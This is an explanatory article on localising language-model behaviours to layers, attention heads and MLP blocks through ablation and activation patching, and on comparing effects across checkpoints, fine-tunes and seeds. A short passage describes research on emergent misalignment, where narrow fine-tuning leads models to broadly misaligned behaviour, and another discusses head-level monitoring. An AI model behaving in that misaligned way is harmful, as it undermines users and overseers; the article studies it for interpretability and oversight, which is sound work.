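# Finding the layers, attention heads and MLPs behind a model's behaviour, and comparing their effects across training runs

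## Components, behaviours and training runs

In language model research, localisation means finding which internal parts of a model a given behaviour depends on. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computation a trained neural network performs. A researcher picks a behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence correctly, interferes with one part of the model at a time, and measures how much the behaviour changes. Most current language models are transformers, which divide naturally into layers, attention heads and MLP blocks, so researchers usually interfere with those. Comparing the measurements with those from another model, such as a later version, a fine-tuned copy or a model trained again from scratch, raises difficulties that don't arise when studying a single model.

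### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, as a candidate for the next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 1 to every logit doesn't change them. A forward pass is one run of a trained model on one prompt, from tokens to logits.

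Many of the founding experiments used GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that is tiny by present standards. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by one MLP block (a multilayer perceptron, or small feed-forward network), for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. Researchers label heads by layer and head number, counting from zero, so 9.6 or L9H6 is head 6 of layer 9. A "component" is any layer, head or MLP block that a researcher treats as a single unit when intervening.

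What connects the components is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At every token position the model keeps one long vector. The vector starts as an embedding, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position, and every component reads from it and adds its own output back in. Write $x_i$ for the stream on entry to layer $i$, $h_{i,j}$ for head $j$ of that layer and $m_i$ for its MLP block. The layer then performs two additions:

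$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_j h_{i,j}(x_i), \qquad x_{i+1} = x_i' + m_i(x_i')$$

All 12 heads in a layer read the same $x_i$ and work in parallel. Elhage and colleagues show that running each head separately and summing the results is equivalent to the description often given in textbooks, where the model joins the heads' vectors end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix. This equivalence lets us treat "the output of head 9.6" as a separate term that can be removed or swapped.

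An attention head moves information between positions. For each position, it computes a set of weights, called the attention pattern, over that position and the earlier ones. It then uses these weights to average vectors drawn from those positions, and adds a transformed version of the result to the residual stream. For instance, a head that puts most of its weight on an earlier name can carry the identity of that name to the position where the model makes its prediction. An MLP block works on each position separately, transforming what the stream already holds there.

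After the last layer, the stream at each position is a sum. In GPT-2 small, leaving aside constant bias terms, it has 157 terms: the embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs. The model rescales this sum (layer normalisation) and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get the logits, so each component makes a nearly separate contribution to each logit. The separation is not exact because the rescaling depends on the whole sum. A larger complication is that a component's output also feeds all later components and changes what they add.

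Newer models mostly keep this plan at larger sizes. *Architecture, Not Scale*, a May 2026 paper on where circuits sit in models of different sizes, lists 32 layers of 32 heads for Pythia-6.9B, or 1,024 heads in total. Its largest Qwen model, Qwen2.5-7B, has 28 heads per layer that share 4 sets of keys and values, the vectors a head uses to compute its attention weights and its averages. Heads that share these vectors are less independent than the heads of GPT-2.

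### A behaviour is a set of prompts and a number

The claim "the model identifies indirect objects" is too vague to test by intervention. To make it testable, researchers specify a set of prompts and a behaviour metric, which is a single number measuring how strongly the behaviour shows in the model's output on a prompt. Changing either the prompts or the metric changes the behaviour being studied.

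The indirect object task is the field's most used example. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced it with sentences of this kind:

"When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"

The correct continuation here is "Mary". John appears twice and is the subject of the second clause, so the drink goes to the other person. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, using a list of 100 English first names and a list of 20 common words for places and objects. Every filler was one token long, so that sentences from the same template lined up token by token. They traced the behaviour in GPT-2 small to a circuit of 26 attention heads.

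Their main metric is the logit difference, which is the logit of the expected answer minus the logit of a chosen alternative:

$$\text{LD} = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$$

A positive value means that Mary is more probable than John under the model. Because the probabilities come from a softmax, their ratio is $e^{\text{LD}}$. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 examples, and on a prompt with that value the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

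Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide to the main intervention method, give two reasons for using the logit difference rather than the probability of "Mary". First, some components raise the logits of all names because a name should come next in the sentence, and subtracting one name's logit from the other's cancels their contribution. Second, the logit difference is close to linear in the residual stream, so a component that adds 1 to it adds about 1 whatever the other components are doing. By contrast, the same 2 extra logits can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value. However, the logit difference rises whether the logit for Mary goes up or the logit for John goes down, so an intervention that merely damages the model can look like an improvement if the model had been favouring John. Heimersheim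 and Nanda advise checking the two answers separately.

Measured performance on this task depends heavily on the choice of metric. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small scores the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but gives the right name only 49% of the probability on average. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a more recent study of the same model and task, reports an accuracy of 79.7% and treats about 80% as normal. These results can all be right, because scoring the right name above one particular wrong name is much easier than scoring it above every other token in the vocabulary, and a model can do the first while failing at the second on a fair share of prompts.

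The prompts limit the claim just as much. Heimersheim and Nanda state plainly that patching results don't show how a model behaves on prompts other than those used. A head that matters on 15 templates of English sentences about shops and gifts may not matter on other text.

### Clean and corrupted prompts

To isolate one behaviour from everything else the model does with a sentence, such as recognising that it is in English, researchers work with pairs. The clean prompt elicits the behaviour. The corrupted prompt differs from it in one detail and does not. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, corrupt the indirect object task by replacing the second "John" with "Mary":

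"When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"

Now the right answer is "John". The researcher still computes Mary minus John, so the metric should come out strongly negative. The gap is the difference between the two readings with no intervention in place:

$$\text{gap} = \text{LD}(\text{clean}) - \text{LD}(\text{corrupted})$$

If the clean prompt gives 3.5 and the corrupted one gives −3.5, the gap is 7. This gap measures how much behaviour the components have to account for, and a component's effect is later judged large or small relative to it.

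Other corruptions are possible, and they ask different things of the model. The variants below adapt some that Heimersheim and Nanda list.

| Names in the corrupted sentence | What changed from "John and Mary … John" | What the pair can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | Which of the two is the subject | Components that track who the indirect object is and where the name stands |
| Alice and Bob … Alice | The names, with the pattern intact | Components that carry the names themselves |
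| John and Mary … Alice | No name repeats | Components that depend on the repetition |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All names, and no name repeats | All components relevant to the task |

The gap also depends on this choice. When Alice hands over the drink, neither John nor Mary is the obvious recipient, so the logit difference should be near zero. The gap is then about half the gap from the first corruption, for the same model and clean sentence. Two papers on "the indirect object task" may therefore use quite different gaps as their reference.

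Researchers still use the task on models other than the one it was designed for. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) takes it as the primary test, with 500 sentences per model on Pythia and Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters. They keep using it because the answer is one token, the wrong answer is obvious, and there is earlier work to check against. Few of the behaviours that worry people about deployed models are this convenient to study, so results on the task are better evidence about the methods than about the behaviour of large systems.

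### Two meanings of "run"

The literature uses "run" for both a forward pass through a model and the training of a model. Zhang and Nanda's clean, corrupted and patched runs are three forward passes of one finished model, while the 45 new training runs in *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) each produced a separate model. The terms "forward pass" and "training run" avoid the ambiguity. A training run is one complete training or fine-tuning of a model, determined by its recipe (architecture, data, optimiser and settings) and its random seed. The seed is a number that sets the random choices made in training, which in *PolyPythias* are the initial values of the parameters and how the training text is divided into batches. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) calls repeated training runs "refits".

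Papers that compare components "across training" do one of three things, and what makes two components comparable differs among them.

One approach is to compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Each model in the Pythia suite, which the research group EleutherAI released for this sort of study, has 154 checkpoints, from step 0 to step 143,000. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) located the circuits for several tasks, including the indirect object task, at every checkpoint. Matching components across checkpoints is straightforward because head 9.6 at step 100,000 is the same head as at step 50,000, after more training.

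Another design is to compare models fine-tuned from one parent, with the parent or with each other. They all start from the same weights, so the head at the same layer and index is a sensible first guess at a head's counterpart. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small on the indirect object task and found that the original heads mostly kept their roles and performed them more strongly, while further heads took up the same roles. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) maps how the importance of each head in a mathematical Qwen model shifts under several kinds of reasoning training. It also includes checkpoints from those training runs, so it combines this design with the previous one. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three fine-tunes of one base model, on medical, financial and sports material. All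 three show emergent misalignment, meaning that narrow training on bad examples has led to bad behaviour well outside the subject of the training. Of 368 candidate heads, three ranked in the top five for all three fine-tunes. The paper ranks heads by how far each shifts an internal representation towards a "misaligned" direction, which doesn't directly measure how often the model gives misaligned answers.

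The hardest design compares models trained from different random seeds. PolyPythias provides models trained from nine new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and Bali and colleagues trained GPT-2 small from scratch five times. The heads in a layer only add their outputs together, so swapping heads 3 and 7 of a layer, along with their weights, would leave the model's function unchanged. Trott (2025) therefore concludes in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that there is no reason to expect the head with a given number to do the same job in two models, even if they share an architecture and training data. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) combines this design with a comparison across checkpoints, following nine seeds of the smallest Pythia model through all 154 checkpoints to look for heads that help determine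 the meaning of ambiguous words.

### Why anyone wants to know

Zhang and Nanda give the usual reasons for localising a behaviour: to find and fix a model's errors, to steer its outputs, and to explain behaviours that nobody designed. Another reason is monitoring. If a few heads reliably take part whenever a model does something unwanted, an overseer could watch those heads rather than rely on the model's text alone.

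All of these uses become much less valuable if the finding holds for only one set of weights. Developers constantly retrain and fine-tune models, and a monitor tied to head 9.6 is useless once another head takes over that function. For this reason, Bali and colleagues treat stability across training runs as a precondition for this kind of oversight. In *Position*, which argues that AI research should study how training produces behaviour, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe that most circuit analyses cover a single model and often a single checkpoint. As a result, nobody usually knows whether a circuit found in GPT-2 small exists under another seed. They also cite a finding from *Start Making Sense(s)* that the layers holding the most responsible heads vary with the seed. Outward behaviour also varies more across seeds than average scores suggest. On two multiple-choice science tests,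 van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy was broadly consistent across seeds, but the models' individual answers agreed only moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Which components does a behaviour depend on in a given model, and does the same component matter more in one training run than in another? Answering the first question for each run and subtracting the results is not enough to answer the second, because the total effect being divided among the components can differ between runs. Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 in the original GPT-2 small. In Chhabra and colleagues' fine-tunes, it was 6.32 after one pass through the fine-tuning data and 26.83 after a hundred. Suppose a head supplies 1 logit of the original 3.56 and 3 of the final 26.83. Its contribution has tripled, but its share has dropped from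 28% to 11%. Whether the head now matters more depends on whether we compare logits or shares, and the measurements don't determine which we should use.

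## Removing or replacing a component's output

To test whether a behaviour depends on a component, a researcher overwrites the component's output during a forward pass and lets the later layers run on the altered residual stream. The resulting change in the behaviour metric is the component's effect, and its size depends on what replaces the original output. The intervention is called ablation if the replacement carries less information about the prompt than the original did, or none, as with zeros, and activation patching if the replacement comes from a forward pass on a second, deliberately chosen prompt.

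### Ablation

Let $A(x)$ be a component's output on prompt $x$, and let $M_A(x,a)$ be the model's prediction on $x$ when the component outputs $a$ instead. The weights stay as they are. The common interventions differ only in $a$:

| Intervention | What replaces $A(x)$ | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | How does the model do if the component adds nothing to the stream? |
| Mean ablation | The average of $A$ over the prompt set | How does it do if the component gives its average output on every prompt? |
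| Resampling | $A(x')$ for another prompt $x'$ drawn at random from the set | How does it do if the component responds to some other prompt? |
| Optimal ablation | The constant $a^*$ that does the least damage | How well could it do at best without the component's information about this prompt? |
| Activation patching | $A(\tilde{x})$ for a paired prompt $\tilde{x}$ | Does the component carry the detail in which the two prompts differ? |

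These methods can have very different effects. Suppose a head writes a single number into the residual stream: 6 on prompts where the first name repeats and 4 on prompts where the second name does, with equally many of each. The behaviour depends only on the difference between these values, not on their average of 5. Mean ablation replaces the output with 5, which removes the difference but keeps the average. Zero ablation removes both, and later layers may need that baseline for unrelated computations. Resampling replaces the output with 6 or 4 at random. Half the time this changes nothing, and half the time it gives later layers the value for the wrong name, which is worse than giving them no information.

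Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two kinds of damage deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of what the component's output conveyed about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement itself, either because the model now treats the prompt as a different one, or because the replacement conflicts with what the other components convey and the later layers receive a combination that never came up in training. Only deletion tells us how much the component matters, so Li and Janson look for the replacement with the least spoofing. Their answer is the constant

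$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x,a),\,M(x)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablated model's prediction is from the intact model's. They use the KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical. No formula gives $a^*$, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

The loss under optimal ablation can't exceed the loss under zero ablation, mean ablation or resampling. In all of these the replacement is independent of the prompt, so the expected loss is an average of the losses from constant replacements, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. Any loss above the optimum must come from spoofing, because the optimal constant also carries no information about the prompt but gives a lower loss.

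The excess is large in practice. Li and Janson ablated the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They compared the results with what they consider the best of the earlier measures, patching from a sentence in which random, distinct names replace the originals.

| Replacement | Rank correlation with patching | Optimal-ablation loss as a share of this method's loss (median component) |
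|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resampled | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |

For the median component, almost nine tenths of the damage under zero ablation came from setting the output to zero rather than from losing the information it carried. Zero ablation also ranks components in an order that agrees only loosely with the order from patching.

One drawback of optimal ablation is that it needs a small training procedure for each component, whereas the other methods need one forward pass per prompt. Another is that the constant can encode whatever the prompts have in common, although it can't depend on the individual prompt. If most prompts in the set had the answer "Paris", the best constant might push the model towards "Paris", and the component would look less important than it is. A varied set of answers avoids this.

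### Patching one head, step by step

Head 9.9 of GPT-2 small is one of three heads that Wang and colleagues called name movers, because they copy a name from earlier in the sentence to the position where the model predicts the next word. Patching this head takes three forward passes on the pair of prompts introduced earlier, in which the corrupted sentence has "Mary" in place of the second "John".

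1. The researcher gives the model the clean prompt and stores the output of head 9.9 at every position. This is the caching step. The sentence has 14 tokens and GPT-2 small's residual stream holds 768 numbers per position, so the cache for this head is 14 vectors of 768 numbers.
2. The researcher gives the model the corrupted prompt, changes nothing, and records the logit difference between Mary and John. Say it is −3.5.
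3. The researcher gives the model the corrupted prompt again. Layers 0 to 8 compute exactly what they did in the second pass. In layer 9, the researcher discards the output of head 9.9 and adds the 14 cached vectors to the stream in its place. The other heads of layer 9 keep their corrupted outputs. The MLP block of layer 9 and the layers after it then read the altered stream and react to it.

If the logit difference in the third pass is −2.1, the head's effect is 1.4 logits, out of a gap of 7 between the clean and corrupted prompts. The first pass can store every component's output, so testing all 144 heads on one pair of prompts takes 2 + 144 = 146 forward passes. Testing every head at every position separately takes 2,018.

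Patching clean outputs into the corrupted forward pass is called denoising, and the reverse is called noising. The two support different conclusions about the component.

Researchers have to copy each cached vector to the matching word, so they build pairs of texts with the same number of tokens. Matching is hard when the texts differ in length. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, patches between a preferred and a rejected answer by cutting both to the shorter length and copying position by position. Tokens at the same position may then have little to do with each other.

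A head may do many things with a sentence. Ablation can't separate them, but patching between a pair of prompts isolates one. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in", which a model should continue with "Rome". Patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds components that track the language. Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds those that deal with the landmark and its location. Patching between a prompt that asks for the Colosseum's city and one that asks for its country finds those that determine which attribute the model recalls.

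### How much to replace at once

The researcher also chooses how large a piece to overwrite. It can be the whole residual stream at some layer, the output of one MLP block or one head, or any of these at a single token position.

The largest of these pieces gives no information. Everything the model computes after layer $i$ depends on the prompt only through the residual stream $x_i$ at all positions, so we can write the logit difference as a function $G_i(x_i)$. If we overwrite the entire stream with its clean value, the result is

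$$G_i(x_i^{\text{clean}}) = \text{LD}(\text{clean})$$

whichever layer we choose. The patched forward pass has become the clean one from that layer on. It recovers 100% of the gap at layer 0, at layer 5 and at layer 11, and a measurement that comes out the same everywhere locates nothing.

Patching the residual stream at one position at a time shows where in the input the relevant information sits at each depth. In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 short Python functions, each with two variants in which the comment or name disagrees with the code, for example because "odd" replaces "even". They patched between the agreeing and disagreeing versions in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Patching at the changed words worked best around layer 2, where it typically recovered the whole gap between the versions (a median of 1.01).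 Patching at the last position also recovered the whole gap, but around layers 23 to 26.

Neither result is surprising, because the two streams differ only at the changed words just after the embedding, and the last position alone determines the model's answer at the end. What happens in the layers between isn't fixed in advance. Abdelsalam and colleagues found a few intermediate tokens, a median of one per comparison, whose patches typically recovered about half the gap around layers 10 and 11. In one example, the token was the "0" in the line of code that tests whether a number is even. They counted only tokens that recovered at least 0.3 of the gap, so the figure of about half leaves out weaker tokens.

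Patching the residual stream at one position carries over everything that earlier layers have written there, so it doesn't identify which component wrote it. To find that component, the researcher has to patch the output of a single head or MLP block, which replaces one term of the sum that makes up the stream and leaves the others corrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda advise patching the stream first, then smaller components.

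When patching single components has almost no effect, some researchers patch the outputs of several adjacent layers together, using a sliding window. The best-known result from this method is about how GPT-2 XL recalls facts.

### Causal tracing of facts in GPT-2 XL

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied where a model stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They tested GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, on 1,000 factual statements that it completes correctly. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising that needs only one prompt. In the clean prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", for example, they created the corrupted forward pass by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, "The Space Needle". The noise came from a normal distribution with three times the standard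 deviation of the model's token embeddings, and they repeated each prompt with ten different draws. They then restored one clean internal state at a time and measured the probability of the right answer, "Seattle".

On average, the noise cut that probability from 27.0% to about 8.5%, a drop of 18.6 percentage points. The residual stream at the last position before the answer necessarily had a large effect in the late layers. Unexpectedly, the stream also had a large effect at a much earlier site, the last token of the subject. Restoring it at that single position in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 points on average.

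Meng and colleagues patched MLP and attention outputs separately. At the last subject token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention in later layers carries the result to the end of the sentence. Traces of GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion) looked similar.

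According to the appendix, the figure of 6.6 points comes from restoring ten adjacent MLP blocks together, and restoring one block at a time had almost no effect. The finding therefore concerns a stretch of about a fifth of the model's depth, not any particular layer.

### Noise or a second prompt

Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment, but replaced the subject with another of the same kind and number of tokens instead of adding noise to it. For example, they paired "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". They assembled 145 such pairs from Meng and colleagues' prompts and patched windows of MLP blocks at the last subject token in GPT-2 XL, once using noise as the corruption and once using the replacement subject.

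When Zhang and Nanda used noise, they saw the peak near layer 16 that Meng and colleagues had reported, but with token replacement it hardly stood out. Across several window sizes, the peak was 2 to 5 times as high with noise as with token replacement, and changing the metric didn't remove the discrepancy. Zhang and Nanda don't conclude that the original peak was an illusion. When GPT-J does addition and subtraction, token replacement gives sharper results than noise, by a factor of up to 4, so one can't correct for noise by assuming that it always exaggerates effects.

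They also tested the sliding window. If the layers in a window acted independently, patching them together should give roughly the sum of their separate effects, but the joint effect was larger. With noise as the corruption, the joint effect at the peak was 1.40 times the sum for windows of 3 layers, 1.75 times for 5, and 1.59 times for 10. Patching single layers produced only a weak peak, at layer 15.

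Zhang and Nanda suggest two explanations. The layers may do something together that none of them does alone, or the window may remove corrupted outputs that single-layer patching leaves in place. When a researcher restores only layer 15, layer 16 still reads a mostly corrupted stream and adds a corrupted output to it. A window that covers both layers overwrites that output too. If the second explanation is right, the peak is partly a product of the method. They recommend patching single layers first, using a window only if the single-layer effects are small, and reporting the result as the joint effect of the whole window.

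Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise and replacement give different results because noise gives the model inputs unlike those it normally receives. No token has an embedding like the noisy ones, so the layers that receive them may not work normally. They looked for evidence in the indirect object task, where they could check their results against the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found. They corrupted the second "John" by adding noise to its embedding or replacing it with "Mary".

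Head 0.10, in the first layer, was an anomaly. On clean prompts, it attends from the second "John" to the first, and its output signals that the name has occurred before, which helps the model answer correctly. But under noise, restoring the head's clean output appeared to hurt performance. This didn't happen with token replacement. Head 0.10 reads the noisy embedding directly, and its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared under noise.

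The name movers also behaved differently. On clean prompts, they put an average of 0.58 of their attention on "Mary", the correct answer. After token replacement, they kept this pattern with the names exchanged, as expected, since the correct answer was then "John". Under noise, they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 and 0.21. This split proves little on its own, because noise is supposed to remove the information about which name repeats, and dividing attention between the names is a sensible response for a model that lacks it.

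Zhang and Nanda found stronger evidence in a follow-up experiment, where they restored the clean outputs of four heads in layers 7 and 8 that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. This recovered the entire gap under token replacement (1.04 of it) but only 0.49 of it under noise. If the noise had only removed the information about which name repeats, restoring these outputs should have repaired the behaviour in both cases, so the noise had also broken something else. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative, and they recommend replacing tokens wherever suitable pairs exist and using noise only as a fallback.

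Another alternative to noise is optimal ablation, which Li and Janson used to redo causal tracing in GPT-2 XL. They replaced the subject's embeddings with a single trained constant, which lowered the right answer's probability from 30.6% to 8.7%, while noise lowered it to 12.3%. The effect of attention at the last token was also concentrated in fewer layers. With the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while no window of that size recovered more than 20.2% with noise. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Zhang and Nanda's MLP experiment had found the opposite pattern, with noise giving the more concentrated result.

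### Effects are relative to the replacement

Together, these experiments support a general objection to localisation, which is that a component's effect on a behaviour depends on what replaces its output. A different replacement can change how components rank. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution among the choices that change the outcome and that researchers often leave implicit. Two papers may disagree about which heads matter only because they used different replacements for the heads' outputs.

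A good pair of prompts makes the choice of replacement output part of the question. There is no single answer to how much head 9.9 matters, but there is one to how much of the difference between two particular prompts it accounts for. Zhang and Nanda's results on the indirect object task show how much the answer depends on the exact question. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect across heads.

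| Corruption by token replacement | Heads detected by logit difference, helping | Heads detected by logit difference, hurting |
|---|---|---|
| Second "John" becomes "Mary" | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| First "John" and "Mary" become two random names | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |

Patching with the first corruption misses two of the three name movers. Patching with the second finds all three but misses the heads that steer them. In the first pair of prompts, the two names and their positions stay the same and only their roles change. In the second, the names change, so the patch picks out the heads that copy a name to the output. Both lists are correct, but seeing only one of them, without the prompts, would give a misleading idea of the circuit.

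Even when both prompts are ordinary sentences, patching combines one component's output from one sentence with everything else from the other, and the later layers may never have processed that combination before. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that such departures from natural activations are common across patching methods, though some are harmless. The same review cites a finding that patching estimates contain interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the original activation and its replacement. This is a reason to use prompt pairs that differ as little as possible.

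Good pairs are also hard to find. Li and Janson point out that researchers have to devise new ones for each behaviour, and that more general behaviours may have no suitable pairs. For example, a prompt on which a model gives a flattering answer has no obvious minimally different counterpart. For cases without a pair, *reward-lens* offers zero ablation, with the warning that zeros are off-distribution by construction.

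### Translation heads, a study from 2026

Recent work applies these methods to behaviours more complex than choosing between two names. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that models use to translate whole sentences. They studied eleven open models, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, translating between English and ten other languages in both directions.

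The clean prompt has five sentences with their translations, then a sixth sentence for the model to translate. It contains no instruction, so the model has to infer the task from the examples. Lasnier and colleagues corrupted this prompt in two ways. In one version, the example translations are correct but in a mixture of other languages, so the prompt no longer shows which language to write in. In the other, the translations are in the right language but are random sentences unrelated to their sources, so the prompt no longer shows that the output should keep the input's meaning.

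A translated sentence has many tokens, and the researchers needed one place to measure. They compared the model's predictions under the clean and the corrupted prompt at each token of the correct translation and chose the token where the two differed most. Then they overwrote one head at a time in the corrupted forward pass. The replacement was the head's average output over many clean prompts, $\bar{a}$, and the effect was the change in the log probability of the correct next token $y$:

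$$\Delta = \log p\big(y \mid \tilde{c},\ a \leftarrow \bar{a}\big) - \log p\big(y \mid \tilde{c}\big)$$

where $\tilde{c}$ is the corrupted prompt. This combines mean ablation with patching. The average keeps what the clean prompts have in common, namely the task, and washes out the particular sentences.

In each translation direction, 5 to 10 heads stood out, fewer than 1% of the total, and they were largely the same heads across directions. The two corruptions identified mostly different heads. For Gemma-3-12B, Lasnier and colleagues compared the top 5% of heads for each corruption and found that 13% of the heads on either list were on both, so about 23% of each list also appears on the other. Two random lists of that length would share about 5%, so the overlap is small but larger than expected by chance.

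Lasnier and colleagues then added the average outputs of about 1% of the heads from each group to the residual stream. With this addition, Gemma-3-12B translated from a prompt with no instruction or example about as well as it did when told what to do. Setting the selected heads to zero damaged translation, and zeroing the language heads left the model unable to write in the right language. Because zeros can do damage of their own, they also zeroed the same number of randomly chosen heads, which did much less harm. The damage therefore can't be explained by zeroing just any 1 or 2% of heads. But the selected heads may write more into the stream than most, in which case zeroing them would be a larger disturbance whatever their function. Zeroing random heads with outputs of similar size would be a stricter control.

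## The effect as a fraction of the behaviour

An effect of 1.4 logits may account for most of a behaviour or very little of it. For head 9.9, the gap between the clean and corrupted prompts was 7 logits, so patching the head recovered a fifth of it. Researchers often report effects as fractions because raw logits from different tasks have no common scale. The fraction still depends on the behaviour metric, and it can be misleading when the gap is close to zero.

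### Dividing by the gap

Write $m$ for the behaviour metric. For denoising, the fraction recovered is

$$f = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

For noising, the counterpart is the fraction lost:

$$f_{\text{lost}} = \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{patched}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Each fraction is 0 if the intervention changes nothing and 1 if it moves the metric to its value on the other prompt. The two fractions for one head can differ because the rest of the model is processing a different prompt in each case.

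Neither fraction changes if we multiply the metric by a positive constant $a$ and add a constant $b$:

$$\frac{(a\,m_{\text{patched}} + b) - (a\,m_{\text{corrupted}} + b)}{(a\,m_{\text{clean}} + b) - (a\,m_{\text{corrupted}} + b)} = \frac{a\,(m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}})}{a\,(m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}})} = f$$

The shift $b$ cancels in each subtraction and the factor $a$ cancels in the division. Suppose a model favours the name Mary over John by 1 logit in any sentence. That adds 1 to all three readings of the logit difference and leaves $f$ unchanged. Doubling every logit also leaves $f$ unchanged, because it makes the model more confident without changing each component's share of the effect. This is why dividing by each run's own gap is useful for comparing training runs. However, $a$ and $b$ cancel only if they are the same in all three forward passes, and nothing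 cancels if the metric changes nonlinearly.

The fraction recovered can change with the metric, and the usual example is a switch from logit differences to probabilities. If the logit difference between Mary and John is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted one and −2 after patching, the fraction recovered is 2/8, or 0.25. If Mary and John are the only possible answers, the probabilities of Mary in the same three forward passes are 0.982, 0.018 and 0.119, and the fraction drops to 0.101/0.964, or about 0.105.

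KL divergence gives a third answer. It measures how far the model's whole output distribution is from the distribution on the clean prompt, so recovery means bringing it down towards zero:

$$f_{\text{KL}} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{patched}})}{D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{corrupted}})}$$

The table keeps the clean and corrupted readings at 4 and −4 and varies the patched one.

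| Logit difference after patching | Fraction by logit difference | Fraction by probability | Fraction by KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.25 | 0.105 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.895 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 1.25 | 1.02 | 0.99 |

Most of the recovery in probability happens as the logit difference rises from −2 to 2. The recovery in KL divergence is already 84% when the model is still undecided between the names. In the last row, the patched model is more confident than the clean one. This is clear from the logit difference but barely visible in the probability. KL divergence can't show it at all, because it is never negative and so $f_{\text{KL}}$ never exceeds 1.

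### What the metric can hide

The choice of metric can change where a behaviour seems to be located. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP blocks in GPT-2 XL, in windows of five layers, at every token of factual statements. They divided the total effect at the last token of the subject by the total at its middle tokens. With token replacement, this ratio was 4.33 when they measured the effect by probability and 1.22 by logit difference. With noise, it was 1.74 and 0.77. The evidence that models recall facts at the last subject token therefore looks much stronger when measured by probability. Under noise, the effect on logit difference was larger at the middle tokens.

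Probability is also a flawed measure because it can't fall below zero. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary" in the indirect object task, the original answer kept an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03 on average. Their detection threshold for a harmful head was −0.027, so a head had to remove nearly all the remaining probability to count. Head 11.10, one of the two harmful heads, scored −0.022 and went undetected, although they did detect it using the logit difference. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005, and they could detect the two harmful heads only by logit difference.

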